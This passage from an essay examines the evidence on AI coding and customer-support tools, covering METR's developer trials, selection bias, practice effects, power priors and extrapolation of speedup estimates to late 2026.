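Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used software outages, when workers had no AI suggestions, to see what workers had learned. In normal periods, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before the worker had AI. During outages a month after a worker got access, chats were hardly shorter than before, but during outages after three months they were clearly shorter. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely showed this improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats that came in during them may have been easier than usual.

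Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2025, more than four years after the company began to introduce the tool, which was based on GPT-3. The 15% gain is therefore a poor guide to what current models would do for a support team. The timing of the gain may be a better guide, because workers who joined later, and so got a more recently updated version, had similar gains in their first month.

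### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found almost the opposite pattern in software. They searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for projects with Cursor configuration files, and treated the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it, and followed both groups month by month until August 2025.

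| Measure | Soon after adoption | Average over all months after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 55% more in the first month, 15% more in the second | 3% more, which could be zero |
| Lines of code added | Three to five times as many in the first month | 29% more |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | Higher, and stayed higher | 30% more |
| Complexity of the code | Higher, and stayed higher | 42% more |

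The gains in output disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. The paper isn't consistent about complexity, which its discussion section puts at 25%. A one-month study of these projects would have reported a large rise in output and could have missed what followed.

One possible reason the boost from Cursor faded is that the code became harder to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that projects with more complex code and more warnings add fewer lines in the following month. But they also estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the boost, and the measured increases were far smaller.

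They think many developers also tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated with it on harder work and stopped. Their evidence is that output stayed higher in months when people were still editing their Cursor configuration. This evidence has a weakness, because people edit configuration files when they are busy with a project anyway.

The same problem affects the date of adoption. Someone may add a Cursor file at the start of a burst of work, which would produce a spike and a decline even if Cursor had no effect. He and colleagues matched projects on six months of earlier activity, checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, and found the same pattern, though weaker, in very active projects. These steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. Also, a configuration file shows only that somebody in the project tried Cursor. Many projects in both groups were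 probably using other AI tools, so the results describe the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already had.

The projects were mostly small. The median project had three contributors and 51 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), while those in METR's trial averaged 23,000 stars. Volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can, and they may have nobody to review their code, so He and colleagues expect both the abandonment and the loss of quality to be worse than in a company. The smaller decline among Microsoft's engineers in 2026 fits that expectation, though those engineers also had newer tools.

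The finding about complexity is more relevant to METR's trial than the counts of lines and commits. METR's 19% slowdown includes time spent on repairs that reviewers asked for but excludes any extra work the code caused later. Projects with strict reviewers may let less complexity through than the small projects in He's study did. If they don't, METR's figure understates how much the tools slow work overall.

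### Experienced users change along with the tools

Even when a study reports its participants' experience with a tool, the same number of hours can mean something different a year later because the tool may have changed. Cursor began as an editor that completed lines and answered questions in a chat window. According to He and colleagues, it gained an agent in November 2024 and made the agent the default in February 2025, the month METR's trial began. The developer with more than 100 hours of Cursor before the trial had probably spent many of them with a product that worked quite differently. Some of what people learn from an old tool may still help with a new one, such as where language models tend to go wrong. But they can also keep habits that no longer help, such as asking for small pieces of code when the new tool could handle the whole change.

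The METR participant who worked on a browser engine described such a shift soon after the trial. During the trial he had worked with the AI on one task at a time. By summer he thought it more promising to write nine detailed task descriptions, start nine agents at once and review their work as it came in. That takes skill at writing specifications and checking code, and less of the patience with a single agent that he had practised in the spring.

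The kind of person who counts as experienced also changes over time. In early 2025, a developer with 100 hours in an AI editor had chosen to adopt it early. As the tools spread, people who use them because their colleagues do, or because a manager asked them to, also reach 100 hours, and there is no reason to expect them to benefit to the same degree. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who described similar difficulties. One said that somebody who had never used generative AI might gain little from it, but succeed on the same problem after six months of learning. Another warned that repeating a study with the same people six months later is not a clean comparison, because they will have become more familiar with language models.

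Practice also changes how people work without AI, which is the other half of the time ratio. Becker and colleagues raise this as a second explanation for the gain they saw above 50 hours of Cursor use: the developer's unaided skills may have weakened. Brynjolfsson's outages suggest that AI can also improve those skills. The two possibilities push the time ratio in opposite directions, as an invented example shows:

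| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| A year later, unaided skills have weakened | 115 | 80 | 0.70 |
| A year later, the AI has taught the user the job | 85 | 80 | 0.94 |

In each case the person takes 80 minutes to do the work with AI, but the ratio moves from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.94, which a reader could mistake for a better or worse tool. The problem is greatest in trials that compare people with themselves, as METR's did. If a separate group works without AI for the whole study, its skills don't drift in this way, but such a group is hard to maintain when people don't want to give up the tools, as some developers told METR in 2026.

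### What to ask about practice and length

Hours of experience are most useful when a paper reports them for the tool in the trial, in roughly the version the participants used. "Familiar with AI" might only mean a year of asking a chatbot everyday questions. Usage logs are better evidence than memory, since one of METR's sixteen developers forgot or left out more than 50 hours. A careful study also measures experience before assigning anyone to a group, then randomises newcomers and experienced users separately so that chance can't put most of the experts in one group. Paskov's interviewees recommend this and say that some studies adjust for skill afterwards instead.

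The training in a trial should resemble what the people you are deciding about would get. In the trials described so far, it ranged from a one-minute video for the Copilot freelancers to a four-hour course for Hong and colleagues' novices. The one-minute video is the closer match for an office that plans to send round a link and a password. If skill matters as much as Willison thinks, a laboratory that assigns an engineer to help each team adopt its tools should expect more benefit than any of these trials found.

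Researchers can show whether the effect changed during the study by reporting it by week or by the number of tasks each person had completed. If the gain was still growing at the end, the average probably understates what practised users get, and if it was shrinking, the average probably overstates it. A steady effect is reassuring only if enough people were still taking part at the end and had a reason to change how they worked. METR's developers had about nine AI-allowed tasks each, and their results might have stayed level for years without their ever writing a set of project instructions.

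The hours each participant spent with the tool matter more than the number of months a study ran. METR's trial ran for months, but its participants averaged only about 17 hours on AI-allowed tasks. Hong's novices could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, although some of them barely used the AI. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long people need to learn the tool, and nobody has measured that for coding agents. A reader who believes it takes 200 hours should treat METR's trial as a study of beginners and expect a repeat with 200-hour users to show a speedup. A reader who believes it takes ten should accept the 19% slowdown as a fair measure of what those tools did for people who knew how to use them.

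## Checking which workers and tasks were left out

The developers with the most practice using AI are often the least willing to give it up for half their work, as a trial like METR's requires. If they refuse, the trial measures only the remaining developers. Those who do take part may withhold the tasks where AI would help them most. Random assignment can't correct for either omission, because it only divides up the tasks that people submit.

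A study has selection bias when its people or tasks differ from those its conclusion is about. METR had this problem when it tried to update its result.

### METR's follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

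| Group | Change in time with AI | Time ratio (confidence interval) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 1.19 (1.02 to 1.39) | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 0.82 (0.62 to 1.09) | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) | 1.04x |

Both follow-up intervals run from a clear time saving to a 9% slowdown. Combining the two groups, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a time saving of about 6%. The 18% boost announced in the posts Bowley criticises comes only from the ten returning developers.

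The change from 1.19 to 0.82 is probably too large to be chance alone. If the two results were independent and both intervals were 95% intervals, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure, and the tools, the developers' practice and the pay had all changed. We can't tell from the raw numbers how much each of these contributed.

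Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more in small new projects. The new recruits worked on more of those than the returning group did, yet AI saved them less time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the new recruits left out more of the work that suited AI.

### How people and tasks dropped out

METR considers the follow-up data an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. A growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they had chosen. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the result and wanting to keep using AI.

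In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another said that doing too much work without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI than before, and that the lower pay probably contributed. A rough calculation shows how pay could matter. If a developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, she spends two hours on it with AI and earns nothing. If she submits it, she has an even chance of two or 20 paid hours, an average of 11. That is nine more hours than she would otherwise have worked. At $50 an hour she earns $550, or about $61 for each extra hour. At $150 an hour she earns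 about $183 for each extra hour.

So a developer who values her time at $100 an hour would submit the task at the old rate and withhold it at the new one. If she values an hour at v dollars and METR pays p, she loses by submitting any task with an expected time ratio below

(v − p) ÷ (v + p)

With v = 100 and p = 50, the cut-off is one third, so she withholds every task she expects AI to speed up more than threefold. With p = 150, the cut-off is negative, so she submits everything. Real developers also dislike tedious work, so some would withhold tasks at either rate. But the calculation shows why a pay cut would first remove the tasks that developers expect AI to speed up most.

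Some tasks dropped out after the random draw. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose a developer submits eight tasks. Six take two hours with or without AI, and two take ten hours without it and two and a half with it. The draw assigns three short tasks and one long task to each condition. If the developer finishes everything, an equation like METR's gives a time ratio of 0.71. If she abandons the long task assigned to be done without AI, the same equation gives 1.00, which shows no benefit. Adjusting for each task's forecast length doesn't fix this, because there is no record of how long the abandoned task would have taken.

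Becker and colleagues had looked for this problem in the first trial. Developers who hadn't accidentally dropped any tasks showed a similar slowdown, and the tasks dropped on purpose didn't look unusual. METR also judged the unfinished tasks in the follow-up to be a less serious problem than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

Time also became harder to record. Developers using coding agents often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. Suppose an agent takes an hour to finish a task that would take the developer an hour alone, and she spends 20 minutes instructing it and checking its work. Her time ratio is 1.0 if she records the whole hour and 0.33 if she records only the 20 minutes. Neither figure includes time lost switching between tasks. Such errors could bias the result in either direction, depending on what each person recorded.

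Some developers also told METR that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or in the number of tests and amount of documentation. If AI led someone to write more tests in the same time, the time ratio would not reflect the benefit.

### A ten-task example

A trial can miss a large effect if workers withhold tasks from it. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, seven of them would take 0.96 hours each and the other three 0.25 hours each. She doesn't want to do those three without AI, so she submits only the seven. The trial then finds a 4% saving, which is correct for those seven tasks but not for all ten.

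With AI, all ten tasks take 7 × 0.96 + 3 × 0.25 = 7.47 hours instead of ten. She saves 25% of her hours, a speedup of 1.34x.

METR's equation would give a different figure for the same ten tasks, because it works with logarithms of time. It averages the logarithms of the ratios and converts the result back:

0.7 × ln 0.96 + 0.3 × ln 0.25 = −0.444, and e^−0.444 = 0.64

On this log-average scale the saving is 36%, a speedup of 1.56x. The total-hours figure measures how much sooner she finishes the whole list, while the log average measures the typical proportional change per task and gives more weight to very large speedups. Any correction for missing tasks has to be made on the scale the trial used.

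The example leaves out three tasks in ten, but METR's survey doesn't show that developers withheld that many. Its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld three tasks in ten and the rest had no such tasks to withhold, only 12% of tasks would be missing. If the missing tasks had a ratio of 0.25 and the others 0.96, the saving across all tasks would be 12.5% of hours, or 18% on the log scale.

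The same arithmetic limits how much missing tasks can explain. To turn a ratio of 0.96 into a twofold speedup in total hours, tasks with a ratio of 0.25 would have to make up about 65% of the work. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, they would have to make up 48% of it. On the log scale, tasks with a ratio of 0.25 would have to make up about 48% of the task list. METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and of tasks, so anyone who believes the new recruits' true speedup is 2x or more needs evidence that more was missing than METR supposes.

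### Why METR calls the result a likely lower bound

The developers who refused to take part probably expected the most from AI, and participants withheld tasks where they expected it to help most. If those expectations were roughly right, the trial missed the largest time savings and its estimate is too low. METR therefore calls the estimate a likely lower bound for these developers. Based on conversations with participants, METR also thinks AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

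The first trial gives some reason to doubt developers' expectations of how much time AI saves, but developers there did rank their tasks sensibly. The follow-up's public data show a similar pattern. In one outside analysis, tasks on which developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, and other tasks took 5% less. So the withheld tasks probably did have larger savings than the submitted ones, though perhaps much smaller than the developers believed.

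Developers who refuse to work without AI may do so because it makes the work faster or less tiring, so their refusal is weaker evidence of speed than it looks. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, takes the refusals as a sign that AI speeds developers up a great deal. But most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

The central estimate is a likely lower bound because selection probably pushed it down, but the true speedup could still be smaller. Chance could have pushed the estimate up, and the intervals still include a slowdown. Problems with recording time could have moved it in either direction. METR therefore calls the data very weak evidence about how much the effect has grown. It is considering other designs, including higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials.

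The outside analysis also tried to estimate the effect of these omissions. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data. For missing tasks, it added the seven-point gap between the two kinds of task to the overall saving of 6%, then averaged the resulting 13% with the original 6% to get 9.5%. For missing developers, it repeated the calculation starting from 25%, the largest estimated saving for any developer, and got 28.5%. The two results average close to 20%, a speedup of about 1.25x.

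The analyst presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately favours large savings. The one-hour threshold came from trying several cut-offs and choosing one that gave a bigger gap, and the best of 57 noisy estimates is usually partly luck. Assuming that half the tasks are missing also goes well beyond METR's survey. In one respect, though, the exercise may be too cautious, because it assumes that AI saves as much time on the missing tasks as on the submitted ones. The developer who withheld 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time, and no adjustment within the observed range can reproduce that. The 20% figure is therefore a useful check on the scale of the problem, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

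### Tasks people do only because AI makes them cheap

Selection can also make AI look more valuable than it is. A developer might withhold a task from a trial because AI would cut it from 20 hours to two. But the task may be on her list only because AI makes it that quick, and she wouldn't have spent 20 hours on it in 2021. Counting 18 hours saved would then overstate what she gained.

METR gives an example with large differences in how long tasks take. An engineer has an eight-hour day and can write documents, which take an hour each, or pull requests, which take five hours each without AI and one hour with it. The value of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so she does best by splitting her time equally between them.

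| | Documents | Pull requests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a worker could do her old eight-hour day's work in 4.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 67%. The tasks she now chooses to fill her day would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 200%. The value of her output rises by 124%. A trial run on the tasks she now chooses would correctly measure the 200% uplift in speed but overstate the increase in value.

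METR's researchers call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which is something a person would never have done without AI and now does only because it is quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that time saved on such tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor. One of the two started using a coding agent to build personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Getting in minutes what would have taken months feels like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him compared with the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while productivity growth in the wider economy remains modest.

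Cunningham (2026), in the draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares time savings from language models to turning lead into gold. If a new process cuts the price of gold by 99%, a person who never bought gold saves nothing on her old purchases. If she then spends 1% of her income on gold items, they would have cost her whole income at the old price, so she seems twice as rich when measured by her new purchases. In reality she has swapped some steel and bronze for gold. Cunningham guesses that much of what language models speed up for him, such as fact-checking and literature reviews, is work he wouldn't otherwise have spent time on.

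Kwa considers a similar possibility for code. AI might speed people up more than 20-fold on code they would never have written by hand, but that code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. For example, he has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. If people work 20 times as fast on code worth 5% as much, an hour of their work produces the same value as an hour of ordinary coding, so there is no gain. If the code is worth 20% as much, they produce four hours' worth. Kwa doesn't think low-value code accounts for most of the gains at AI companies, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

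The ten-task example shows how the two biases can meet in the same three tasks. Without AI, the developer does seven ordinary tasks in seven hours and skips the other three. With AI she does all ten in 7.47 hours. How much more she achieves per hour depends on the value of the extra three:

| Value of each extra task, compared with an ordinary one | Rise in value per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 34% |
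| 50% | 14% |
| 25% | 4% |

In the last row, each extra task is worth only the quarter of an hour that the developer spends on it, so the trial's estimate of a 4% saving is almost right about value even though it leaves out those three tasks. If she would have had to do them anyway, the estimate misses nearly all of the gain. A list of withheld tasks can show which case applies only if it also records whether she would have done each one by hand.

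This problem makes successive trials hard to compare. Most developers in METR's first trial weren't using AI much when they listed their tasks, so their lists probably resembled ordinary work from before AI. Cunningham points out that participants in later trials will already have AI, which will have changed the tasks they list. In the follow-up, some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of task that suited AI's strengths. A repeat trial with the same people on the same projects could therefore find a larger time saving partly because the listed tasks had changed.

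### Tasks that researchers choose

In many trials the researchers choose the tasks, so participants cannot withhold any. But the result then depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, a 2022 trial of Copilot, used a single narrow task. Everyone built a toy web server that read a request as text and returned the right reply, without handling any real network traffic. Participants could see the 12 automatic tests their code had to pass, and the clock stopped at the first version that passed them all. They earned more for finishing faster, from $20 for over two and a half hours up to $160 for under half an hour. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a 56% reduction with a wide confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

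Giving everyone the same task made the measurement more precise, but a trial with one task provides no evidence about how the effect varies between tasks, however many people take part. Becker and colleagues argue that this task is unlike most software development and probably similar to a lot of code in the model's training data, which would favour the AI. The Copilot researchers also contrast it with work on large shared projects and call for studies of other tasks. They go on to consider what a 55.8% gain would mean for American workers in computing and mathematics, who earned $464.8 billion in 2021, but a trial in which people wrote one simple server doesn't support applying the figure to that whole workforce.

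The participants were also a selected group. The researchers sent 166 offers on Upwork, a freelancing site, and 95 people accepted. Most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India and Pakistan, with a median income of $10,000 to $19,000 a year. Thirty-five people in each group finished, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. The average times cover only these finishers. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have quit, their long times would raise only the Copilot average and make the tool look less useful than it was. The difference in completion rates was small enough to be due to chance.

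*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that varied the tasks but kept the tool and the workforce the same. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work higher. The researchers chose another task that was beyond GPT-4 but that consultants could solve themselves. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

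Readers would recommend the tool if they saw only the results from the 18 tasks, and warn against it if they saw only the result from the other problem. A firm's result would depend on its mix of work and on how well its staff could tell the tasks the tool helps with from those it doesn't. Which tasks it helps with also changes with the model, since a newer one may handle the problem GPT-4 failed on and fail on something else.

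METR's first trial came closer to ordinary work because developers brought their own tasks, but the two-hour limit and the restriction to programming still limited the range of tasks. Developers described the tasks as standard but on the shorter side. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* calls the slowdown plausible for "a selected kind of tasks" and predicts that people will misread it as a broader claim. An agent that saves time mainly on week-long projects, or on emails and meetings, would show little of that benefit in a trial with these limits.

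### Where trials take place

Companies that agree to a trial may also differ from those that would later use its results. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured how much this matters using an unusually large set of trials from outside AI. Opower, an American company, worked with electricity suppliers to post letters to households comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, there had been 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers.

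Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the results of the next 101. Even after he adjusted for differences between the households, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use, in a programme that press reports credited with savings of around 2%. Nationwide, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity a year at retail prices.

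Each of the ten trials was sound, but the early sites were unusual. Suppliers in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas adopted the letters sooner, and their customers responded more. Suppliers also started with the households that used the most electricity, which had more to save, and expanded later. Investor-owned suppliers tended to join late, and their customers responded less. An even earlier experiment, with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, found effects three to six times larger than the first ten trials did.

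Running more trials doesn't remove this bias if the same kinds of organisation keep volunteering. Adjusting for the differences researchers can see helps only if the remaining differences are unrelated to the effect. Allcott calls this assumption "external unconfoundedness", and he doubts that it held for a national prediction even after 111 trials.

In a similar case from medicine, two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear the main artery in the neck was relatively effective. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards, and later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice.

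Workplace trials of AI come from a few firms that volunteered, including Microsoft, Accenture, Google, Procter & Gamble and Boston Consulting Group. These firms have large staffs, good records and managers interested enough to run an experiment, so AI could work better there than in an average company. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and some of the researchers who tested Copilot worked for the two companies. This may affect where they ran trials and how much help participants had, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

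The bias can also go the other way. Allcott points out that organisations willing to try new things may already use other effective programmes, leaving less for the next one to add. Microsoft's engineers in 2026 are a likely example, since they had Copilot before they had command-line agents. The large, familiar codebases in METR's first trial probably made AI less useful than it would be elsewhere. Results from the firms and from METR's projects may therefore err in opposite directions, but averaging them wouldn't give the effect in a typical workplace, because neither group was chosen to represent one.

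Acceptance rates show roughly how much selection could have occurred. Allcott recounts that evaluators of American job training in the 1980s approached 200 sites, and only 16 agreed to take part. In the Copilot trial, freelancers accepted 57% of offers. METR reports that refusals rose in its follow-up but doesn't give a rate, so readers can't tell whether the 57 developers were most of those it approached or a small share.

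A company's own records, such as output before and after its staff got the tool, may be a less accurate guide to the tool's effect than randomised trials at other firms. In Allcott's data on the Opower letters, predictions from randomised trials at other sites were more accurate than non-randomised estimates from the same site, even with the selection bias. A firm's own figures cover the right people and tasks, but the staff who take up a tool first may be the ones who were already speeding up.

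## Adjusting an old result to today's systems

A reader who knows how a trial's tools, users and tasks differ from today's still needs an estimate of the current effect. METR's first trial found a time ratio of 1.19 with tools from spring 2025. A forecaster in December 2026 who wants an estimate for similar developers can widen that result, keeping 1.19 as the best guess but trusting it less. She can also shift it, moving the best guess by however much she expects the effect to have changed.

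When a result is old, people often widen the uncertainty around its estimate when they ought to shift the estimate itself. Someone who trusts the 19% slowdown less because of its age still believes, with less confidence, that AI slows these developers down. That makes sense only if 20 months of new models were as likely to deepen the slowdown as to reduce it, and few people believe that.

### The arithmetic on a log scale

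Both adjustments are easier in logarithms, because you can add the logs of ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. The natural logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174. METR's interval of 1.02 to 1.39 is 0.020 to 0.329 in logs. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is (0.329 − 0.020) ÷ 3.92 = 0.079.

Doubling the standard error widens the range to 0.87–1.62 and leaves the centre at 1.19. If the forecaster treats that range as her own uncertainty, the chance that AI speeds these developers up rises from about 1% to 14%. Widening the range further can't raise that chance above 50%, because the centre is still a slowdown.

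To shift the estimate, she needs the yearly change in the log time ratio (g) and the number of years since the trial (t):

log time ratio today = old log time ratio + g × t

variance today = variance of the trial + variance of g × t²

The variance is the square of the standard error. The number of years, t, is squared because an error in the yearly change, g, builds up over time. If g is wrong by 0.2, the estimate is wrong by 0.4 after two years. A negative g means AI helps more as time passes. Widening is the special case in which the best estimate of g is zero but g is uncertain.

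Suppose she thinks g is −0.3, with a standard error of 0.2. After 20 months the log time ratio is 0.174 − 0.3 × 1.67 = −0.326, which is a time ratio of 0.72, or a speedup of 1.39x. The variance is 0.006 + 0.04 × 2.78 = 0.117, which gives a 95% range for the speedup of 0.71x to 2.7x. Only about 5% of that variance comes from the trial. The range would be almost as wide if METR had recruited ten times as many developers, so better evidence about g would help her much more than a larger trial from 2025.

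### The power prior

Medical statisticians face a related problem when they want to use an old trial in the analysis of a new one. One standard tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000:

prior for θ ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the quantity of interest, such as the effect of a drug. L is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of θ fits the old data, and π₀ is what the statistician believed about θ before seeing any data. The weight a₀ ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them in full. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* uses the method to include data from one cancer trial in the analysis of another, and points out that a smaller a₀ gives the prior heavier tails, so extreme values of θ become more plausible.

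An old study of n patients, given a weight of a₀, counts as roughly a₀ × n patients. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for choosing a weight below 1. A very large old study might overwhelm a small new one, and the two might differ in their procedures or participants.

If a result is summed up by an estimate and a standard error, and π₀ is flat, the power prior divides the standard error by the square root of a₀ and leaves the estimate alone. For METR's first trial:

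| Weight a₀ | Counts as | Centre | 95% range | Chance of a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 tasks | 1.19 | 1.02 to 1.39 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 62 tasks | 1.19 | 0.87 to 1.62 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 25 tasks | 1.19 | 0.73 to 1.94 | 24% |

So the power prior widens the uncertainty around the old estimate. It moves the estimate only when there are new data, and then towards them but not past them. If the forecaster combines the first trial with METR's result for the ten developers who returned for its follow-up (0.82), the time ratio is 1.09 with the first trial at full weight, 0.97 at a weight of 0.25 and 0.82 at zero. No weight gives a ratio below 0.82, even if she is asking about a date a year after both trials.

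Choosing the weight is also difficult, which *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports as the major criticism of the method. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) notes that how much to borrow has been an open question since the method appeared. Statisticians can run the analysis with several fixed weights and see how much the result changes, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests. They can also treat a₀ as unknown and let the agreement between old and new data inform it, one of the "dynamic" methods that *From priors to performance* (2026) reviews. That requires new data of the same kind, which the reader of a stale AI trial lacks.

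The power prior suits differences whose direction is unknown, such as those between the patients of two hospitals. It is a reasonable way to allow for the chance that METR's 16 developers were unusual. For a change with a likely direction, the forecaster needs an estimate of g.

### Extending METR's two trials to December 2026

The most direct source for g is the pair of METR trials, since ten developers worked in both under nearly the same rules. The log time ratio was 0.174 (standard error 0.079) in the first trial and −0.198 (0.144) for the returning developers in the follow-up. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, so its midpoint is April. The follow-up began in August 2025, and METR reported on it in February 2026. This estimate assumes that the midpoints are seven months apart and that the log time ratio changes linearly over time.

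The change over seven months is −0.198 − 0.174 = −0.372, or −0.64 a year. At that rate the time ratio nearly halves every year. December 2026 is 20 months after April 2025, so:

log time ratio = 0.174 − 0.372 × (20 ÷ 7) = −0.889

This is a time ratio of 0.41, or a speedup of about 2.4x.

The variance needs more care than the general formula allows, because g here comes partly from the first trial. If chance made that trial's result too high, it also made the fall afterwards look too steep, and the two errors partly cancel. Rewriting the estimate as a weighted sum of the two results deals with this:

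log time ratio = 2.857 × (−0.198) − 1.857 × 0.174

variance = 2.857² × 0.144² + 1.857² × 0.079² = 0.191

The standard error is 0.437, and the 95% range for the speedup is 1.03x to 5.7x. Treating g as independent of the first trial would have given a range of 0.96x to 6.2x.

These numbers illustrate the method and shouldn't go into a forecast as they stand. The two groups of developers differ, and selection distorts the follow-up result. Extending that result to December 2026 also multiplies every error in it by 2.857. The table shows how much the central estimate moves when one assumption changes.

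| Change to the calculation | Speedup in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4x |
| Trials six months apart | 2.9x |
| Trials nine months apart | 1.9x |
| New recruits in place of returning developers | 1.6x |
| Returning developers and new recruits combined | 1.7x |
| Follow-up ratio 10% lower, to allow for withheld tasks | 3.3x |

The straight line is an assumption. Extended back to a year before the first trial, it implies that AI more than doubled the time these developers took, which can't be right because they could have stopped using it. Extended forwards, it gives 4.6x by December 2027, which requires that AI keep cutting the time people spend deciding what they want and checking what they get. Other growth rules, such as the one the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts, would give different answers from the same two points.

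### A company that tried to double its output

Most of the newer evidence comes from studies without a randomised comparison group. Their estimates of AI's effect are less reliable than a trial's, but they cover more people, newer tools and much longer periods.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper's lead researcher also led the study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its developers first used Cursor, then mostly Claude Code.

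Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this comparison, output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026, which is their main estimate.

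The other methods, which treat adoption as a single step, give estimates from 14% to 42%. The lowest come from methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, and these attribute much of the company-wide surge of early 2026 to changes that affected everyone in those months. New models became available to the whole company at the same time, so removing those shared changes may also remove part of the effect of better models.

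The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into more pull requests to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the study has only rough measures of quality. He and colleagues say their estimates are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company was an unusually favourable place for AI.

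This study can correct for practice, since METR's first trial covered only about 17 hours of it per developer. In a month-by-month analysis, the gain was 1.51x three months after a developer started, 1.55x after six and 1.99x after nine. The study can also correct for the age of the code. Output rose by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be chance. The codebases in METR's first trial averaged about ten years old, so 2.4x looks high for them, even considering that the 12% averages early and later months of use.

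The data from He and colleagues can't be used to estimate a yearly rate of model improvement. They tested whether output jumped after three model releases, then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, when there was no real one. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Practice, model quality and the company's enthusiasm all increased together, so the data can't separate their effects.

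### From writing code to releasing software

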